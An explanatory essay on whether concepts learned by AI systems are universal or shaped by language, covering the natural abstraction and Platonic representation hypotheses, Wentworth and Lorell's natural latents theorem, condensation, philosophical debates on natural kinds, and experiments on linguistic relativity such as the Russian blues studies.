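# Are the concepts that AI systems learn universal, or do they follow language and culture?

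## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

English speakers use one word, "uncle", for a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) reports that speakers of Northern Sami, a language of northern Scandinavia, call the first *eahki*, the second *čeahci* and the third *eanu*. Mandarin also has a separate word for each of the three (*bófù*, *shūfù*, *jiùfù*), as well as one for a father's sister's husband and another for a mother's sister's husband, whom English speakers also call uncles.

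Suppose a language model, a program trained to predict text, has learned from a large amount of text in all three languages and translates well between them. It may have learned the broad English group and split it when writing Northern Sami, or learned the narrow groups and merge them for English. It may have learned only parts, such as "parent", "brother" and "older than", and combine them into whichever group a sentence needs. It may also use groupings that no language has a name for. The translations could look the same in every case, so finding out which grouping the model has learned requires examining its errors or inner workings, or training it again on other languages.

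The same question arises for colours, emotions, tools, laws and almost anything else people talk about. Some AI researchers expect any capable learner to reach much the same concepts, because the structure of the world favours them. Linguists and psychologists have gathered evidence that people who speak different languages sort things into different categories, and an AI system that learns from human text might learn whichever categories that text uses.

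### Concepts, words and boundaries

A concept is a grouping that a mind or a model uses to predict and generalise, whether or not a word exists for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), similarly defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that is recognisable across contexts. It adds that a concept need not have any natural human description. A category is the set of things that a concept or a word covers, and its boundary separates those things from everything else.

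People often have a concept without having a word for it. An English-speaking child can know that her father's elder brother is the uncle who will inherit the farm, and treat him accordingly, though English has no special word for him. Linguists call the missing word a lexical gap. Khishigsuren and colleagues count a gap wherever speakers can express a concept only by freely combining other words, as in "father's elder brother". They ignore words that only specialists know, so they count a gap in English for "nephew or niece" even though "nibling" exists. English speakers can still think of their siblings' children as a group. The team's database lists 37,370 gaps in kinship vocabulary across 699 languages, but a gap doesn't show whether speakers also lack the concept.

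Whether a model counts as having a word can depend on the test. In *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026), a benchmark of kinship terms in Hindi, Korean and Tamil, two of the five models did much better at picking the right term from a list than at using it in a message they wrote.

People can also share a word and a concept but disagree about the concept's boundaries. One English family might call a mother's sister's husband "uncle" while another calls him by his first name, even though both agree about the central cases. A test that used only central cases would miss this difference.

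### What researchers find inside a model

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Some papers use "embedding" for any such list, at any stage of the model's processing. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a toy example with two numbers per list, "uncle" could be (3, 1), "aunt" (3, −1) and "tractor" (−1, 0).

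The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer is one step of processing that adds to the numbers in each list. For example, a layer might bring in information from neighbouring words, so that "bank" gets different numbers in "river bank" than in "bank loan". A token's list at a given layer is its representation at that layer.

A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that responds to one recognisable kind of input. In the toy example, the first number is high for "uncle" and "aunt" and low for "tractor", so it could serve as a feature for relatives. The second number separates the male relative from the female one. Barez and colleagues call such a pattern a feature only if raising or lowering it also changes the model's behaviour in the matching way.

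An interpretability label is the name that a person or an automated system gives to a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it. "Relative", "parent's sibling" and "person" all fit the first number above, and the three words in the example are not enough to choose between them. Labels on real features are based on many more examples, but Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about them. They say that calling a feature a "borzoi detector", after the breed of dog, may reflect a subjective human choice. Some labels come ready-made from WordNet, a lexical database of English whose basic unit is the synset, a set of synonymous word senses treated as one concept.

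Two networks can arrange words in the same way but give them different numbers, because each network has its own axes. In the first network, multiplying the lists for "uncle" and "aunt" number by number and adding the results gives 8, and doing the same for "uncle" and "tractor" gives −3. A second network might have "uncle" at (−1, 3), "aunt" at (1, 3) and "tractor" at (0, −1). Every number differs from the one in the same place in the first network, but the sums are still 8 and −3, because the second set of lists is the first set rotated by 90 degrees. Representational similarity is a score for how far two networks, or two languages, arrange the same items in the same way, and such scores can be unaffected by a rotation like this.

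Three tools come up repeatedly in this research:

- A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal list as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary.
- The logit lens converts a middle layer's list straight into word predictions, as if that layer were the last.
- Activation patching copies a list from one run of a model into another to see what it causes. One could insert the list for "aunt" into a sentence about an uncle and check whether the model goes on to write "she".

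### Three claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims. The first is that most of what happens inside a physical system makes no difference far away, so a short summary is enough for prediction. To predict how a gearbox will move, for example, one needs to know a gear's angle of rotation but not what its atoms are doing. The second is that everyday human concepts are summaries of this sort, and the third is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones. Wentworth treats the hypothesis as something to test in the real world, though *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) has since proved that under certain conditions one learner's concepts must translate into another's.

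An early objection came from linguistic relativity. A commenter on the essay pointed out that human brains are nearly identical, yet different languages, cultures and academic fields produce different abstractions. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a later essay on the evidence, credits John Maxwell with separating two versions of the claim. The "unique" version is that people and machines converge on one natural set of concepts. The "useful" version is that the number of good concepts is limited, and a capable AI will probably have learned ours among others.

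Wentworth answers such objections with the example of snow. Islanders near the equator never encounter it and will not have the concept, so learners need not share all their concepts. But he holds that natural abstractions are discrete, with gaps between them. Two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow therefore have the same one, and people who draw finer distinctions are using additional concepts from the same set. English and Northern Sami speakers would then have chosen different concepts from that set, and "uncle" would not be a counterexample. I think this reply is fair, but it has a drawback.

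The more concepts there are available to learn, the less the hypothesis predicts about which ones a given learner will learn. Anyone who wants to find a particular human concept inside a model needs that prediction.

The Platonic representation hypothesis is only about neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable, even when their training data and objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's cave because the hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as shadows of the same world, which a good enough learner can recover from them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, on which models converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations, from a strong one, on which they recover the structure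 of reality itself. The difference matters for the uncle example because the kinship habits of English-speaking writers are part of what generates English text. Models could therefore converge as the modest reading predicts and still have learned a local custom.

Linguistic relativity is the claim that the language a person speaks influences how that person categorises, remembers or perceives. Few linguists now accept the strong form, linguistic determinism, which is the claim that language determines thought. Experiments support the weak form, that language has some influence, though the effects are generally small. Many writers call the idea the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, after the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, though neither put it forward as a hypothesis.

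Weak relativity is compatible with the useful version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, since language could influence which good concepts a speaker relies on. Determinism and the unique version cannot both be right. Findings about people do not automatically apply to models. A child meets uncles before learning the word "uncle", but a text-only model learns about them through text alone, so its training language could plausibly matter more than a native language does for a person.

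### Four meanings of "universal"

Researchers call concepts and features "universal" in at least four senses, often without saying which they mean. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process program code, similarly criticizes the literature for mostly treating universality as a single yes-or-no question.

In the narrowest sense, universality means that the same structures appear when researchers train one design on one dataset from different random starting points. Even this is disputed. Researchers had claimed that small networks trained on identical data to do clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 makes 2) formed entirely different circuits, meaning groups of connected parts that carry out a task. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined such networks and found that their underlying geometry was equivalent. In small language models, *Polymorphism Is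 Rotation* (2026) found that the features of two training runs match only after a rotation, like the right-angle turn in the toy example, so whether the runs agree depends on whether a match after rotation counts.

A wider claim is that concepts are the same across architectures and modalities, meaning across networks of different designs and networks that learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim of this kind. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. They consider strong universality less well supported and report that recent studies found the similarity results behind it fragile.

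Sameness across human languages can mean that their vocabularies divide things into the same categories, or that a multilingual model processes many languages with the same internal components. The evidence for the second is mixed. *What, Where, and How* reviews research finding that models reuse circuits for grammatical processes that languages share, but keep separate components for processes specific to one language. Researchers have also found English in the middle layers of multilingual models, so it is unclear whether the shared components are neutral between languages.

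The broadest sense of "universal" is sameness across all possible minds, including animals, aliens and AI systems nobody has built. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a weaker version, covering only "a wide variety" of learners. *Abstractions are not Natural* tests the idea by imagining two systems with the same goals and the same freedom to explore, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. If only the first learns "blue", a defender of the hypothesis can reasonably attribute the difference to the cameras. Huh and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own claim, since touch can convey shape but not colour. But no result could count against a claim about all minds unless its defenders say in advance which differences in senses, data and needs would excuse a mismatch.

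Evidence that concepts are universal in one of these senses is not evidence that they are universal in the next. A hundred runs of one network on English text might all produce a single broad "uncle" grouping without showing what training on Northern Sami would produce. An image model and a text model might agree because the people who captioned the images and the people who wrote the text shared a language. The shared language would then be a confound, a second cause that would produce the same result as the cause being tested. If every human language had a word for "mother", the reason might be how humans are born and raised, which is little guide to a mind without parents. Failure does carry over to the broader senses, so if runs on identical data reliably produced different concepts, broader claims about those concepts would fail too, provided that the measure had not counted a rotation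 as a difference.

### Why the answer matters

Some proposals for alignment depend on finding human concepts inside a model. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about how atoms are arranged, so a designer who wants a system to act on human concerns needs a way to identify the system's concepts of those things. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the concepts should already be there. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes the most hopeful case, "alignment by default", in which a model trained without labelled examples learns a simple representation of human values and a further stage of training uses it.

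Commenting on that essay, Wentworth put the probability that the hypothesis holds and that the things humans care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, up from an earlier estimate of about 70%. Wentworth was less sure that human values are themselves natural abstractions, and cited differences between cultures as the main kind of argument against it.

The question matters more immediately for interpretability, because researchers describe its results using the names of human categories. An engineer who monitors a feature labelled "deception" assumes that it activates on what the engineer means by the word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, discuss a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017, a single unit whose activity tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. They would give it a new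 name, so that nobody assumes it matches human sentiment. They start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts and do not set out to prove it, but they cite a suggestive case in which researchers extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. The concepts were new to the players, but the players could learn them, which fits the menu picture about as well as it fits the paper's premise.

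A feature labelled "uncle" could have several explanations. Parents' brothers may form a real group in the world, which any learner would find useful. The model may have learned the grouping from text written by English speakers. Or the feature may respond to something else, and "uncle" was the nearest word the researcher had.

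## The mathematical argument that different learners should share concepts

If any learner would find it useful to group parents' brothers together, two learners who have never been in contact should end up with concepts that translate into each other. It is hard to say when this must happen, because two models can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem and ask what a concept must be like for one learner to be certain that every other learner with the same predictions can reconstruct it.

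### The conditions and the theorem

Alice and Bob are idealised statistical reasoners. Both observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, which could be two regions of a photograph or readings from two different days, and both assign the same probability to every combination of values. Each uses a latent, a variable that neither can observe directly, to explain why X₁ and X₂ tend to go together. Their latents may look completely different.

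Most everyday concepts are latents in this sense. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay explaining Wentworth and Lorell's approach, gives the example of a ball. A toddler senses only patterns of light and touch and must infer from them that there is a ball and that balls in general bounce.

A latent Λ can meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once one knows Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Whatever information the two observations share goes through Λ.
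- Redundancy: each observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell use the term "natural latent" for a latent that meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of the gas. Someone can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about one chunk by examining the other.

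The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. Under that assumption, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

The "if" half has a short proof when the conditions hold exactly. When Bob's latent is fixed at one value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Alice's latent, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with a single value of Alice's, and a table of these pairs is the translation.

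For the "only if" half, suppose that Bob uses X₁ itself as a latent. The rules permit this because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂, as redundancy requires.

The guarantee covers translation from Bob's latent to Alice's, but not the reverse. If Bob tracks the temperature and the position of one molecule, while Alice tracks only the temperature, Bob's latent determines Alice's, but Alice's doesn't include the molecule's position. When both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

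### Two thousand coin flips

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, where X₁ is the first 1,000 flips and X₂ is the last 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂, because once you know the bias, X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂.

The coin's bias is also approximately redundant, because either batch of 1,000 flips alone is enough to estimate it closely. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the two batches might contain 612 and 589 heads, which gives estimates of 0.612 and 0.589. The typical error of such an estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1000), or about 0.0155. The error is largest for a fair coin, at about 0.016.

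Wentworth and Lorell work out the exact numbers for a cruder variable, the median of a batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. They assume that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Someone who has seen only the second batch then has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias very close to 0.5. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful version of the proof halves that bound.

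Anyone who thinks in terms of the coin's bias can derive the concept "mostly heads", but they can't recover the bias from "mostly heads" alone, because it covers every bias from 0.5 to 1. A person who knows only that the coin favours heads, and then sees 900 heads in the first batch, should expect about 900 in the second.

| Latent | Does it make the batches independent? | Does each batch reveal it? |
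|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Yes, to within about 0.016 |
| Whether the coin favours heads or tails | No, the head counts still have a correlation of about 0.99 | Yes, unless the bias is very close to 0.5 |
| A full record of the first batch | Yes | Only the first batch does |

### Learners with different senses, data or goals

The theorem allows Alice and Bob to each have observations that the other lacks, as long as they share X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about those. It would therefore apply to an alien that could see some of what humans see, but only for that part of the world. The published version tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still requires the two learners' predictions to agree exactly, which never happens with real learners.

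Different training data is a more serious problem, because it can change which latents are natural. Suppose two chapters of a Northern Sami novel, X₁ and X₂, both call the same man *čeahci*, a father's younger brother. A latent that records only "uncle" doesn't mediate between the chapters, since a reader who knows that he is an uncle can still use the word in one chapter to predict the word in the other. The latent has to record which kind of uncle he is. In an English novel that never mentions which brother is older, "uncle" might be enough. The theorem could therefore hold for both novels and still give a narrow concept for the Sami novel and a broad one for the English novel.

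*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* argues that latents belong to an environment. It gives the example of visitors from another planet, who might arrive without our concepts and pick up some of them after looking around. The essay adds that language models have mostly observed a huge body of human-written text, which differs greatly from the physical world.

Goals don't appear in the theorem, though in practice they affect which observations a learner predicts. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive but unproven reason to expect learners with different goals to use natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which suits a system with limited capacity, and the largest one that is redundant, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input.

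Redundancy is also a demanding condition. No single atom in a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" is not a natural latent over atoms, though it could be one over larger pieces. An earlier draft of the paper, from March 2025, required only that hiding any one observation loses no information about the latent. With this weaker condition, the draft needed an extra assumption about how Alice's latent relates to Bob's, and two natural latents could still differ by containing unrelated random noise.

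### Why the theorem does not fix a line between blue and green

Let X₁ and X₂ be two patches of a painted wall in even light. The hue of the paint can be estimated from either patch with little error, and the patches' other details, such as dust and brush marks, are nearly independent of each other. Hue is an approximate natural latent for the same reason that the coin's bias is.

If we replace the hue with a choice between "green" and "blue", divided somewhere in the turquoise, we can still tell the category from either patch unless the paint is very close to the line. But someone who knows only that the wall is green can see that one patch is a yellowish green and predict that the other will be yellowish too. The patches are still correlated once we know the category, just as the two batches were once we knew "mostly heads", so the category isn't a natural latent.

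This argument is the same wherever the line is drawn. Adding lines helps a little with mediation, but once the bands are about as narrow as the error in reading a hue, one patch is often not enough to tell which band the paint is in.

The theorem does provide a translation from hue into any such category. Anyone who tracks hue can learn where another person draws the line and apply it. The theorem doesn't guarantee a translation between two languages that draw the line in different places, and it neither predicts nor rules out that languages will agree on where to draw it. If surveys of colour naming find agreement, something else must explain it, such as human eyes or the colours of the things people most need to talk about.

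The result would be different in a town where all the paint came from two tins, one green and one blue. The category would then determine the hue, and it would be a natural latent. So a boundary can be natural where the environment has a gap, and finding out where the gaps are takes evidence. There are often gaps between animal species, but whether there are gaps between kinds of uncle depends partly on how the people around them behave.

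### What the theorems leave out

In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's research programme before the theorem took its present form. They agreed that some abstractions are much better than others, and that most possible ones are useless to any learner. But they objected that the mathematics gave little support to the programme's main claims.

No theorem shows that evolution or training leads a learner to use natural abstractions, and this is the most important gap in the argument. The 2025 result does not fill it, because that result concerns what learners could translate if they had latents of the right kind.

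Wentworth's answer about snow relied on natural abstractions being discrete, with nothing in between, but Chan and colleagues point out that no result shows this. For example, one can measure a spinning gear's speed and temperature from many parts of it. One can also measure any weighted sum of the two this way, such as three times the speed plus half the temperature, and varying the weights gives a continuous family of candidate abstractions. The theorems pick out all the redundant information at once and don't divide it into separate concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has the same limitation, because a reversible scrambling of a natural latent is also a natural latent.

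The results also depend on how one divides the world into variables. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles that are either both on the left or both on the right. If the variables are the two positions, each reveals the side. But if they are the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, only the centre of mass reveals it, so the redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions. A defender of the argument can reply that physical influences are local, which makes it natural to divide the world into neighbouring regions of space and time. That seems right for gears and gases, but it is less clear what the neighbouring regions would be in a body of text or in the obligations between relatives.

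Finally, the theorems are about information, not how a learner stores it. Chan and colleagues mention functions from cryptography that are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function contains all the information in the input, but nobody can recover it in practice. Similarly, Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's even if there is no usable way to translate between them. This matters for interpretability researchers, who hope to find a concept as a simple direction in a network, because the theorems could hold for a network that has no such direction.

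One of their criticisms is now somewhat weaker. Earlier results were about infinite distance, where even the speed of a gear can't be detected. The 2025 theorem applies to two observations at any distance and has explicit error bounds.

### Condensation

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on these questions. It lists Sam Eisenstat, whose theory of condensation starts from a similar idea and does divide information into separate concepts.

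Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerks keep the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The notebooks should be organized so that clerks fetch as little text as possible in total. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so if differential equations have their own notebook, tagged for both subjects, a clerk fetches only one copy for a visitor who asks about both.

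For any set of questions, a clerk would fetch the notebook for that set and all the more general notebooks that go with it. Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the notebooks perfectly, their versions of this pile contain the same information. When the organisation is good but imperfect, some information ends up in neighbouring notebooks, and recovering it takes a slightly larger pile.

In *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. They also work through an example with 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can be perfectly accurate but badly organised, because answering a question about one late point requires everything before it. A model with separate variables for the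 groups and the clusters does much better because one point is enough to locate its cluster fairly accurately, which again requires data with gaps.

Without gaps, learners' concepts agree less closely. *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) considers a random walk, a path in which every step goes up or down with equal chance. A learner can describe the path by recording its position at some point near the middle, then at a point within each part, and so on. Two learners who choose different points both satisfy the theory's independence condition exactly, but their variables don't match one to one. A few of one learner's variables together nearly determine each of the other's. Two languages with different colour boundaries might be related in a similar way, though nobody has proved this.

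In this theory, the concepts a learner needs depend heavily on the list of questions. Demski prefers to call the starting variables "questions of interest", because dividing observations into variables already imposes a set of concepts on them. If people at one desk often ask which brother will inherit the farm, their clerks will want a notebook about birth order among brothers. A desk where nobody asks this can do without the notebook, and both desks could still be perfectly organised.

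### Scale and instruments

Some critics go further and argue that even temperature depends on the observer. To calculate the entropy of a gas in the classical theory, a physicist has to divide a continuous range of molecular states into cells. The result depends on the size of the cells, which the motion of the molecules doesn't determine. The critics add that an observer gets data only by interacting with the world at some scale, using instruments built on existing theories. Photographs, medical scans and satellite images all reflect what people could measure and thought worth recording. If networks trained on such data learn similar concepts, they may have converged on a description of the world as it appears at human scale.

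The objection is weaker than it sounds in the case of temperature. An estimate from a chunk of ten molecules is typically off by about a quarter, but a chunk of a million or more gives the temperature to within about a tenth of a percent. Observers who use chunks that large will therefore agree. An observer the size of a molecule wouldn't have the concept of temperature, but it would also be making different observations, which the theorem already allows for.

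Other systems have no such range. In a simple physical model of a magnet near its critical temperature, regions that point up contain islands that point down, which contain smaller islands that point up, and so on. *Research Directions in Condensation* treats such systems as an open problem, since it is unclear how far two ways of summarising them would agree. The objection about data is also stronger for language models than for gases, because language models get their data about the world from human writers.

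### Concepts and words

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis respond to evidence from languages by arguing that the hypothesis is about concepts rather than words, so a language lacking a word for a concept doesn't count against it. Wentworth and Lorell add that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. So few examples can't single out one meaning from all the possible ways of grouping things, so the child must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word.

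This is a good reply to the claim that differences in vocabulary refute the hypothesis, but it also means that similar vocabularies can't count as strong evidence for it. The argument from babies is also weaker than it might seem, because human children share nearly identical brains, and a network might narrow down the candidates differently.

The distinction between concepts and words is also less clear for a text-only model, because it observes only words and its latents have to account for them, as with the two novels.

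### The older dispute in philosophy

Philosophers have long debated whether there are natural kinds, which are categories that follow the structure of the world. Chan and colleagues compare the natural abstraction hypothesis to the view that natural kinds exist, except that the hypothesis also covers artefacts. Cars, for example, are probably a natural abstraction, but philosophers disagree about whether they can be a natural kind.

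Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that observations alone can't tell a learner which categories to use. He defined "grue" as applying to things examined before some future time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. (Linguists use the same word for a colour term that covers both green and blue.) Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words give conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that time. Neither word is inherently simpler, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the time to define "green". Goodman's answer was that people rely on the words that have served them in past predictions, which makes good categories partly a matter of linguistic history.

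Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't solve this problem. It assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, so if the observations include the later emeralds, it excludes a learner who expects them to be blue. Something else, such as evolution or the design of a network, must lead real learners to expect green.

Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, developed in the 1980s and 1990s, is closer to the mathematics. Boyd held that many kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Members of a bird species tend to share a shape, a song and a diet because of common descent and interbreeding, even though no single property is essential and the species' boundary may be vague. A species resembles an approximate natural latent because one can often identify it from the song alone and then predict the diet. But Boyd also thought that which clusters count as kinds depends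 on what a field of study needs to explain.

John Dupré gave that dependence a larger role in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), which defended "promiscuous realism", the view that there are many equally legitimate ways to classify the same things, which serve different purposes and cut across each other. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, while cooks have good reasons to keep them apart from lilies, and neither group is wrong about the plants. Dupré's view fits the useful version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that the number of good concepts is limited, as long as the number of good purposes is limited too, but it conflicts with the unique version.

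In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson attacked the opposite extreme, the idea that two groups of people could have concepts so different that neither could translate the other's language. Davidson argued that we can recognise noises as a language only by interpreting many of them as sensible remarks about things we also know about. If we could translate nothing, we would have no reason to think that the speakers had concepts at all. Davidson noted that Whorf, who claimed that the Hopi language contained a metaphysics alien to English, used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

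This argument reaches a conclusion like Wentworth and Lorell's, but it rests on what interpretation requires and does not assume that the world has natural divisions. It also allows for much local variation. Speakers can disagree about where blue ends, or have three words where English has "uncle", as long as they share enough other beliefs to explain the difference.

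## Experiments with speakers of different languages

### Hopi time

Whorf's account of Hopi, the language in Davidson's example, relied mostly on one speaker, Ernest Naquayouma, who lived in New York. Whorf concluded that Hopi speakers have no intuition of time as flowing smoothly from the future, through the present, into the past, and that their language has no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to time. He also claimed that they don't count days as if days were objects, and that they say the equivalent of "on the third day" where English speakers say "three days".

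The linguist Ekkehart Malotki did four years of research on the Hopi reservation and in 1983 published a 600-page study with hundreds of Hopi words and constructions for time. Hopi verbs take a suffix, *-ni*, for future events, and speakers count days in the ceremonial calendar. Many linguists took the book as a refutation of Whorf. His defenders reply that he denied only that the Hopi had one particular concept of time, and that he had described Hopi adverbs that place events in time.

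Both sides argued from grammar and vocabulary, which is weak evidence about how Hopi speakers think. It is circular to infer a different way of thinking from a different grammar and then say that the grammar caused it. Eric Lenneberg made this objection in 1953, thirty years before Malotki's book, and he and the psychologist Roger Brown began testing people's memory for colours. Since then, researchers have looked for differences in tasks that people can do without speaking.

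Experiments have now tested whether language affects how people judge time, though not with Hopi speakers. English speakers usually describe duration as length ("a long night"), while Greek speakers tend to describe it as size or amount ("a big night"). Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *The long and small of it*, asked both groups to estimate durations in tasks that involved no language. Irrelevant information about length affected the English speakers' estimates more than the Greek speakers'. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review a similar experiment in which the length of a line misled Swedish speakers and the fullness of a container misled Spanish speakers. People who spoke both languages made the error that matched the language of the session. Because the error changed with the language, it looks like a temporary bias in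 judgement rather than a different understanding of time.

### Russian blues

Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) tested whether this affects how people see. The experimenters showed people three blue squares and timed how quickly they could say which of the bottom two matched the top one. The squares stayed in view, so the task needed little memory, and it had a right answer, so nobody had to guess what the experimenters wanted.

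They analysed 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers, all from the Boston area. Each person later sorted the 20 shades into light and dark, which showed where that person's own boundary lay. People did the matching task once on its own, once while remembering a pattern on a grid, and once while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number. The average times for similar shades, in milliseconds, were:

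| Second task | Russian speakers, across their boundary | Russian speakers, on one side of it | Russian advantage at the boundary | English advantage at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 124 | 14 |
| Remembering a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 108 | 11 |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | −65 | 3 |

The Russian speakers were faster when the two shades had different names, unless they were rehearsing digits. (The reversal in the last row was not statistically significant.) They had no advantage when the shades were less similar. The English speakers put the line between light and dark blue in almost the same place, so they could make the distinction, but it didn't affect their speed.

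With no second task, the Russian speakers were also less accurate across the boundary, at 87% against 93%. They might have been trading accuracy for speed, but Winawer and colleagues concluded from two further analyses that this could not explain the result.

*Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) proposed a different explanation. Dark blues are harder to tell apart than light ones, and the original analysis had averaged dark and light pairs together, with only four trials for each pair. The Russian speakers were slower overall, and slow responders tend to lose more time on hard pairs. Their average time for pairs on one side of the boundary could therefore have been high for reasons unrelated to words. But this doesn't easily explain the last row of the table. The same colours appeared in all three conditions,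 and any such artefact should have been largest while the Russian speakers were rehearsing digits, because they were slowest then.

Martinovic and colleagues then repeated the matching task in Aberdeen, with 17 Russian speakers, 18 controls and 40 trials for each pair. Neither group had an advantage at the boundary. This was not an exact replication, because their monitor could show only 15 of the 20 shades, most of the Russian speakers came from the Baltic states and had been bilingual since early childhood, and seven of the controls had a first language other than English.

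Their second experiment is harder to dismiss. They tested 26 people in Moscow who had grown up speaking only Russian. The participants were faster across the boundary between *goluboy* and green, so the method could detect an effect of categories, but they were no faster across the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy*. That second boundary also moved when the experimenters showed more light shades or more dark ones.

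The largest test so far also found no significant effect. *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination* (Vanek, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) had 3,912 people play a game in which they quickly chose the blue tile that completed a grid. The players had 80 native languages between them, 16 of which have separate words for lighter and darker blue. Contrary to the team's predictions, speakers of those 16 languages did not differ significantly from the rest in speed or accuracy. *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search* (Wakui and colleagues, 2025) did report an effect of colour categories, so the dispute isn't over, but a second word for blue probably gives people little or no advantage in telling blues apart.

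### Seeing, deciding and remembering

Korean has a word for a blue-green that has no name in English, but Korean and English speakers can detect equally small colour differences there. This is evidence that words do not change colour vision itself, because such a change should alter the smallest difference a person can detect. Korean speakers are faster to tell apart colours on either side of their extra boundary only when the difference is already easy to see, which suggests that the word affects a decision or where people direct their attention.

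Other experiments compared the two halves of the visual field. What a person sees on the right goes first to the left side of the brain, which does most of the language processing in most people, so any effect of words should be stronger on the right. Gilbert, Regier and colleagues reported this in 2006. They showed English speakers a ring of coloured squares with one square of a different colour, and people found a blue square among green ones especially quickly when it was on the right.

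Later researchers mostly failed to reproduce the left–right difference. Xie and Alanwar describe ten versions of the experiment, with 230 observers, in which category effects appeared equally in both halves of the visual field. Another study of visual search found no category effect in either half, and a direct replication of the original task also failed. They no longer rely on the left–right difference, though they still rely on the original Russian result.

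*Language and Color Perception*, a study of Mongolian and Chinese speakers, summarises an experiment on Greek, which also has two basic words for blue. The experimenters measured an electrical response that the brain produces when something breaks a visual pattern. A change from one Greek blue to the other produced a larger response in Greek speakers than in English speakers. The participants were watching for a change of shape and had no reason to name the colours, so the experiment is better evidence that people don't use colour words only as a deliberate strategy. It shows that the two groups' brains registered the change differently, but not that the colours looked different to them.

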